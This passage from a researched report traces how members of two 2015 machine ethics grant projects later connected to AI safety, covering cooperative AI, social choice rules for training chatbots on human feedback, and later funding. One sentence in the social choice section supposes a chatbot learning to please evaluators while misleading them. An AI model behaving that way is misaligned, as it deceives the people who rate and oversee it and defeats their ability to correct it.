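In 2016, about a year into the grants, Francesca Rossi was in closer contact with AI safety researchers than Vincent Conitzer was. She gave a talk on moral preferences at a colloquium series on "robust and beneficial AI", which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held in Berkeley from 27 May to 17 June. Kumar also connects her with the series' two-day workshop on transparency, which covered how people could understand an AI system's internal states well enough to predict its behaviour and correct its errors.

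In an interview that Kumar reproduced that September, the interviewer paraphrased Conitzer as saying that he saw no viable threat of AI wiping out humanity, then or for a long time to come, and that his team was not working to prevent one. Conitzer's quoted remarks support this. He thought AI with human flexibility was "still quite far away", and he said that progress on moral tradeoffs "doesn't require superintelligent AI". He did think it made sense to plan some way ahead, and his team joined a panel at an AAAI workshop on research directions for keeping AI beneficial.

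Ten years later, Conitzer has the stronger documented ties to AI safety.

### Conitzer and cooperation between AI systems

Conitzer left Duke for Carnegie Mellon University, where he directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. Researchers in cooperative AI study how AI systems that serve different people or companies can avoid outcomes that are bad for all of them. According to Duke University's *Vincent Conitzer*, he led student teams on moral AI at Duke until 2021 and is now an adjunct professor there.

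The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds such research, gave the lab $500,000 for 2021 to 2025 to learn how to avoid "catastrophic cooperation failure between AI systems". According to the foundation's *Announcements*, the Center on Emerging Risk Research would provide another $3 million. The same center, later renamed Polaris Ventures, also set up the foundation with a grant of $15 million, according to EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*. The foundation credits its $15 million to Macroscopic Ventures, presumably the same donor under a newer name. The lab's $3.5 million, more than 17 times what FLI recommended for the Duke project, therefore seems to come from a single source.

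In an undated profile, *Vincent Conitzer*, the Future of Life Institute asked Conitzer why he cares about "AI existential safety". He answered that AI systems will increasingly deal with one another directly, with little chance for people to step in, and that if each stubbornly pursues its own objectives, all the parties may end up far worse off than if they had cooperated. In a talk published in December 2023 by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, he called such outcomes "tragedies of algorithmic interaction". Both statements are consistent with his 2016 view of rogue AI, because the catastrophic risk he now works on could arise even if every system did what its owner wanted.

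He hopes designers can build AI agents that are unlike human players. The trust game from the Duke project shows how this could help. With selfish players, player 1 keeps her $100 because she expects nothing back. Now suppose each player sends a program to play, and the programs can read each other's code. Player 2 can send one that always returns $150. Player 1's program reads this and hands over the money. Player 2 gets $150 instead of nothing, so even a completely selfish player 2 has a reason to send that program.

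The prisoner's dilemma is harder because both players move at once. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4. Both could send a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which would earn them 3 each. A player who switched to a different program would face a defector and get at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Conitzer's profile lists this field, open-source game theory, among his lab's research directions.

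The idea is difficult to apply to current AI systems. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will not cooperate with one that differs by a single harmless line. Neither another system nor a person can predict what a neural network will do by reading the billions of numbers inside it.

This research also no longer addresses the Duke team's original question, which was what player 2 owes player 1 after she has trusted him. With readable programs, he returns the money because committing to do so benefits him, regardless of whether he owes it to her. Cooperation can also be bad for other people. Two pricing programs could cooperate by keeping prices high, and a designer who wants to prevent this needs some view of what the programs owe customers. Cooperative AI may need machine ethics in such cases, but it isn't a continuation of it.

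### Social choice and human feedback

Conitzer's other line of safety research is about what a program should do when people's judgments conflict, a question from the Duke project. Open Philanthropy gave a grant for a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley on social choice for AI ethics and safety, and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI provided further support. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) presents the argument that grew out of the workshop. Russell is one of its twelve authors.

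They begin with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to train chatbots. People compare answers and pick the better one. Engineers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual method assumes that everyone's choices reflect one true standard, apart from random error. Suppose 60 evaluators like frank answers about religion and 40 like cautious ones. The method treats their disagreement as random error, but it still has to produce a single set of scores, so it combines all 100 people's views by a rule that nobody deliberately chose.

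Written principles do not avoid the problem, since someone has to decide who writes them and what to do when the writers disagree. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers are already making collective decisions and should use the theory of how to make them. They expect this to make the system fairer, the feedback on questions of fact more accurate, and the result more widely accepted. The feedback becomes more accurate only if people make different mistakes. As with the Duke team's training data, combining their judgments does not correct an error that most evaluators share.

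Social choice theory cannot supply a perfect rule for combining people's preferences. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, only a rule that lets one person dictate the result can meet three requirements. The rule must turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options only by how people rank those two. Every other rule fails at least one of these requirements, and which ones it fails varies from rule to rule.

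An example from the 2024 paper shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the options are three answers to a question about assisted dying. Answer A states an opinion, B presents both sides, and C refers the user to experts. The table shows how 23 evaluators rank them.

| Evaluators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
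| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda count, an answer earns two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.

Instant runoff removes C, the answer with the fewest first-place votes, and gives its six votes to those evaluators' second choices. A then beats B 12 to 11.

Under ranked pairs, the analyst compares two answers at a time. Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8), so the preferences form a cycle. The rule drops the narrowest majority, A over B. That leaves B ahead of C and C ahead of A, so B wins.

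The chatbot would give an opinion, present both sides or refer the user elsewhere, depending only on the rule.

Conitzer and colleagues note that some standard forms of training on human feedback in effect use the Borda count, which gives an answer one point for each answer ranked below it. Under this rule, adding a near-copy of one answer can change which answer wins. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer answer X to answer Y, so X wins when these are the only options. A developer then adds Z, a slightly clumsier version of Y, and everyone ranks it just below Y. X gets two points from each of the 60, or 120 in total. Y gets one point from each of the 60 and two from each of the other 40, or 140, so Y wins even though no one has changed their mind about X and Y. This matters for chatbots because near-copies are common when a developer draws several answers from the same model. The Duke kidney weights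 had a related weakness, because a patient's rank depended on which other profiles were on the list.

Evaluators can also exaggerate. Suppose one of them thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If the system takes the average, her honest rating produces a score of 5, but she can lower it to 4 by rating the answer 0. If the system takes the median, the score is 6 whatever rating she gives, so she has no reason to lie. The drawback is that the median doesn't reflect how much she dislikes the answer.

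The paper proposes several places to put an explicit rule. The simplest is to have a small jury rank each set of answers, combine the rankings by a chosen rule, and train the reward model on the result. Another is to train a model that predicts how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, then use it to simulate a representative sample of the population. The score of answer *y* to prompt *x* would be

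score(x, y) = W(r₁(x, y), …, r_N(x, y)),

where r_i is the predicted rating of simulated person *i* and W is the rule for combining ratings. A system could even hold a simulated vote each time it answers a user.

Simulated voters are only as accurate as the model used to create them, and the Duke stability study found that people's answers vary from day to day. Conitzer and colleagues cite the Duke work on indecision and ask whether designers should correct for such effects. They worry that "correcting" people's answers could become a way to remove inconvenient ones.

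The 2024 paper also takes up an idea from the Padova project. In 2016, Greene, Rossi and colleagues asked whether ethical principles could enter a group decision as an extra voter. The 2024 paper cites them and suggests making principles the only voters. People would rank answers and justify the rankings by principles from a fixed menu. The system would learn to rate answers by each principle separately and then to combine the ratings. This hybrid design for language models is the clearest example in alignment research of combining ideas from the two 2015 projects. Like the other proposals, it is only a sketch, and the paper reports no experiment in which a chatbot trained this way behaved better.

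If a group disagrees too deeply to settle on one compromise, its members could build separate AI systems. But those systems might conflict with each other, which is the problem Conitzer's lab studies.

Baum and Slavkovik object that voting cannot replace moral argument. Someone has to decide who gets a vote, how to ask for people's views and which rule to apply, and each of these is a moral decision. The example with 23 evaluators supports them, since calculating the result under each rule doesn't settle which answer the chatbot ought to give. Conitzer and his co-authors allow for this objection by treating the selection of evaluators as a research question and asking whether an expert's vote should count for more. Their case for making the rule explicit still holds, because people need to know what the rule is before they can argue about it.

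A good voting rule also doesn't ensure that a system will follow the result. A chatbot could learn to please evaluators while misleading them, even if the developers had counted the votes fairly. Social choice therefore addresses the question of whose values a system should follow, which is the part of alignment closest to machine ethics.

### Templeton, OpenAI and moral judgments

Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong stayed at Duke and kept using the team's second method, learning from people's answers. Their next grant came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which has no particular focus on AI safety. The foundation lists the grant, *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence*, at $205,147 for July 2018 to August 2020, slightly more than FLI had recommended for the whole Duke project.

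The aim was to improve people's judgments rather than to make AI safe. The researchers planned to study how ignorance, bias and fatigue distort moral judgments, compare judgments within and between groups, combine them to guide social choices, and find out how to present the results so that decision-makers would listen. According to the project description, computers can avoid "ignorance, confusion, and partiality". This is too optimistic for a program that learns from human answers, which can contain all three. The description also states that people must remain involved, so the program would advise and not decide.

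The two also wrote *Moral AI*, a 2024 book for general readers, with Conitzer. It shows that the three were still working together on ethics and AI after Conitzer left Duke, but it does not by itself tie them to AI safety.

OpenAI's grant is harder to classify. eWeek reports that the company awarded $1 million to "Making Moral AI", with Sinnott-Armstrong as principal investigator and Schaich Borg as co-investigator. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Duke University moral algorithms funded by OpenAI*, the project aims to develop algorithms that predict human moral judgments in medicine, law and business when morally relevant features conflict. This is close to what the Duke team proposed to FLI in 2015, but the grant is five times as large. Press reports describe a three-year grant ending in 2025, whereas Duke University's *Making Moral AI* lists the dates as July 2022 to June 2026.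 Duke may have extended the project, though its record doesn't mention an extension.

Sinnott-Armstrong told a reporter who asked about the research that he was not allowed to discuss it, according to heise online's *Predicting moral decisions*. However, at least three of the team's papers acknowledge OpenAI's support: the 2024 study of how stable moral preferences are, the 2024 simulations of active learning, and the interviews by Keswani and colleagues. The first and third concern kidney patients, and the second uses simulated people, so none contains results about law or business.

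A company that wanted an algorithm for moral judgment would find these papers more useful as a warning about where one is likely to fail than as a finished tool. The papers do not indicate that OpenAI has used the work in a product.

OpenAI's grant is best treated as a partial tie to AI safety, since whether it counts as safety funding depends on how one sees the company. OpenAI employs alignment researchers, and predicting moral judgments could help to align a system. But the company also sells AI systems, and the grant's stated aim mentions neither catastrophic risk nor loss of control.

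### Freedman's move to Berkeley

Rachel Freedman changed direction most clearly. She began the kidney study as an undergraduate at Duke, and by 2024 she was at Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Her earlier papers, cited in the social choice paper, show how her subject changed. In 2021 she wrote with Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan about "choice set misspecification", which occurs when a system is wrong about the options a person had. If a canteen has run out of curry and a diner takes pasta, a system that treats curry as available will wrongly infer that she prefers pasta to curry. In 2023 Freedman wrote with Russell and others about choosing which human "teacher" to ask for feedback. She also co-wrote a 2023 survey of the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

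These papers are about the general problem of how machines learn from people, and moral judgments are only one possible use. She had early experience with the same problem from the kidney study, which also turned people's choices into weights for an algorithm. The FLI grant plausibly helped bring her into the field, though she might have entered it anyway.

### Rossi and her co-workers

Rossi has since worked in AI ethics and in the leadership of AI research. She moved to IBM, at first on leave from Padova, and became its global leader for AI ethics. She served on the board of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016 to develop good practice. She was president of AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, from 2022 to 2024, and led its 2025 report on the future of AI research.

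All these posts gave her influence over how researchers and companies discuss the risks of AI. None was at an organisation devoted to AI safety, so they are weaker evidence that she stayed in the field than Conitzer's lab or Freedman's place at Berkeley are for them. They do show that she kept working on the subject of the grant after the money ended.

Her research supports the same conclusion. Her work with Nicholas Mattei on "ethically bounded" AI drew on concerns that AI safety researchers share. She has since worked on an AI architecture named after the psychological distinction between fast and slow thinking, which the queue-jumping study she co-wrote also uses. This work continues an idea from the 2016 proposal, that a machine should judge when a simple rule should give way to more careful reasoning.

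There is little evidence that her co-workers on the grant had later ties to AI safety. Joshua Greene's best-known output from the project was "Our Driverless Dilemma", a machine ethics article published in *Science* in 2016, during the grant. According to Kumar, Greene argued that car makers have poor incentives to be open about how their vehicles choose, and that both ethical theory and common moral intuitions fall short of what such machines need. He also expected the problem to change once cars acted as a coordinated system instead of separately.

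John Tasioulas moved from London to Oxford to become the first director of the Institute for Ethics in AI, which studies the ethics of AI in general. Conitzer lists the institute as one of his affiliations in the 2024 social choice paper, so it now links the two 2015 projects.

Brent Venable taught an independent study course called "Ethics for Artificial Intelligence" in spring 2016, which FLI lists among the project's results. She continued to work with Rossi on CP-nets and later on agents that learn constraints from demonstrations. She therefore stayed with the grant's subject, though mostly within Rossi's group.

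Brian Williams's part of the project was risk-bounded planning, or planning with a limit on risk. This is safety as spacecraft engineers use the word. He specialised in it before the grant, so a later paper by him on the subject would not show that he had moved towards AI safety.

### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy, the second funder of the 2015 round, reviewed it after a year and a half. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* mentions neither the Duke project nor Rossi's. The update leaves most projects unnamed to avoid unwarranted damage to their reputations, so the omission doesn't show what Open Philanthropy thought of either one.

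Open Philanthropy's grant was mainly meant to help the field of AI safety grow. Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition and had since joined Open Philanthropy, judged four projects particularly likely to do this. Nine others seemed promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. It was less interested in six projects on policy and strategy. Another eight went to people or groups in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway, and two supported a training organisation and its summer programme. Dewey had low confidence in these judgments because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. If these groups do not overlap, they cover 29 of the 37 grants. The Duke and Padova projects were university research in computer science and philosophy, so they were probably among either the 13 that Dewey liked or the eight unplaced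 grants.

Open Philanthropy was also surprised by how little many projects cost. Many lasted three years with an average budget of about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect to pay for one graduate student. Duke's $200,000 comes to about $67,000 a year if the team spread it over three years. That could support a student project such as the kidney study but could hardly have paid for everything in the original summary, which may partly explain why the ethical solution concept never appeared in finished form.

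The review raises a concern about projects that were about safety in name only, rather than attempts to solve open problems in "AI control or reliability". By that standard, Rossi's limits on risk count as AI safety, but most of the Duke project does not. The concern also covers researchers who would have done the same work without a grant. According to Templeton's project description, the Duke team began trying to program morality into computers in 2015, the year of the FLI grant. This suggests that the collaboration was new, although its members brought established methods to it.

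### Who moved and what the field took in

Some researchers on the two main teams developed ties to AI safety by changing what they studied, while others did so because people in AI safety became interested in the subject they already studied.

Conitzer's work on voting is mostly a case of the second kind. He had published on how to elicit votes as early as 2002, long before chatbots gave developers a reason to combine thousands of conflicting opinions. By 2026 there was enough work of this kind for a survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, which describes alignment as partly a matter of "establishing fair principles for incorporating the diversity of values people actually hold". In 2015 that description would have fit the Duke proposal better than it fit most AI safety research. Cooperative AI is different. Conitzer already knew game theory, but failures of cooperation between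 advanced AI systems were a new problem for him, and he took it up with new funders and a new lab.

That field is growing as well. In *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, dated June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation offers grants of up to $1 million for research on the risks of large numbers of interacting AI agents. The foundation has also funded work closely related to the Duke project, listing $233,264 for Ariel Procaccia of Harvard to study how an AI system can serve a group whose members want different things.

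Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong's research is now labelled as alignment work, but it has changed less than the label suggests. The Duke team's first proposal appeared at AAAI in 2017 in a track for new ideas. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) lists the team's *Moral Change or Noise?* as due to appear at the same conference in 2026, in a track on alignment. That paper mentions existential threats among the failures that people have attributed to misaligned AI, but its participants still choose between pairs of kidney patients. The work is still relevant to alignment because chatbot developers also train on choices between pairs, often with the same Bradley-Terry model, so evidence that people's choices shift over time matters to them too.

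Freedman's employer, co-authors and research questions all changed. Rossi seems to have changed direction the least. She was on FLI's advisory board before the competition, and she has worked on ethical limits for AI ever since.

FLI cannot take much of the credit for AI safety widening to include social choice and game theory, since chatbots and new donors would probably have drawn those fields in anyway. As one possible early effect of FLI's work, Open Philanthropy reports that Russell argued for language similar to FLI's in a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation. The foundation's programme director had contacted him partly because of FLI's 2015 open letter, so the letter may have mattered more than the grants.

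The table shows whether each person has each of the four safety ties. "Not established" means that evidence is lacking, so the person may still have the tie.

| Person | Funding | Institution or co-authors | Venue | Public position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent Conitzer | Strong: $3.5 million for his lab, from 2021 | Strong: directs the cooperative AI lab; 2024 paper with Russell | Berkeley workshop and FAR.AI talk, 2023; AAAI alignment track, 2026 | FLI profile on existential safety |
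| Jana Schaich Borg | Partial: OpenAI, 2022–2026 | Papers with Conitzer | AAAI alignment track, 2026 | Not established |
| Walter Sinnott-Armstrong | Partial: OpenAI, 2022–2026 | Papers with Conitzer | AAAI alignment track, 2026 | Not established |
| Rachel Freedman | Not established | Strong: Center for Human-Compatible AI; papers with Russell | Paper from the Berkeley workshop, 2024 | Co-wrote the 2024 case for social choice in alignment |
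| Francesca Rossi | Not established | Partial: AI ethics at IBM; Partnership on AI; AAAI | MIRI colloquium, 2016, during the grant | FLI adviser by January 2015; case for ethical limits, 2019 |
| Joshua Greene | Not established | Not established | Not established | Article on driverless cars, 2016, during the grant |
| John Tasioulas | Not established | Partial: Institute for Ethics in AI, Oxford | Not established | Not established |
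| Brent Venable | Not established | Partial: continued work with Rossi | Not established | Not established |
| Brian Williams | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
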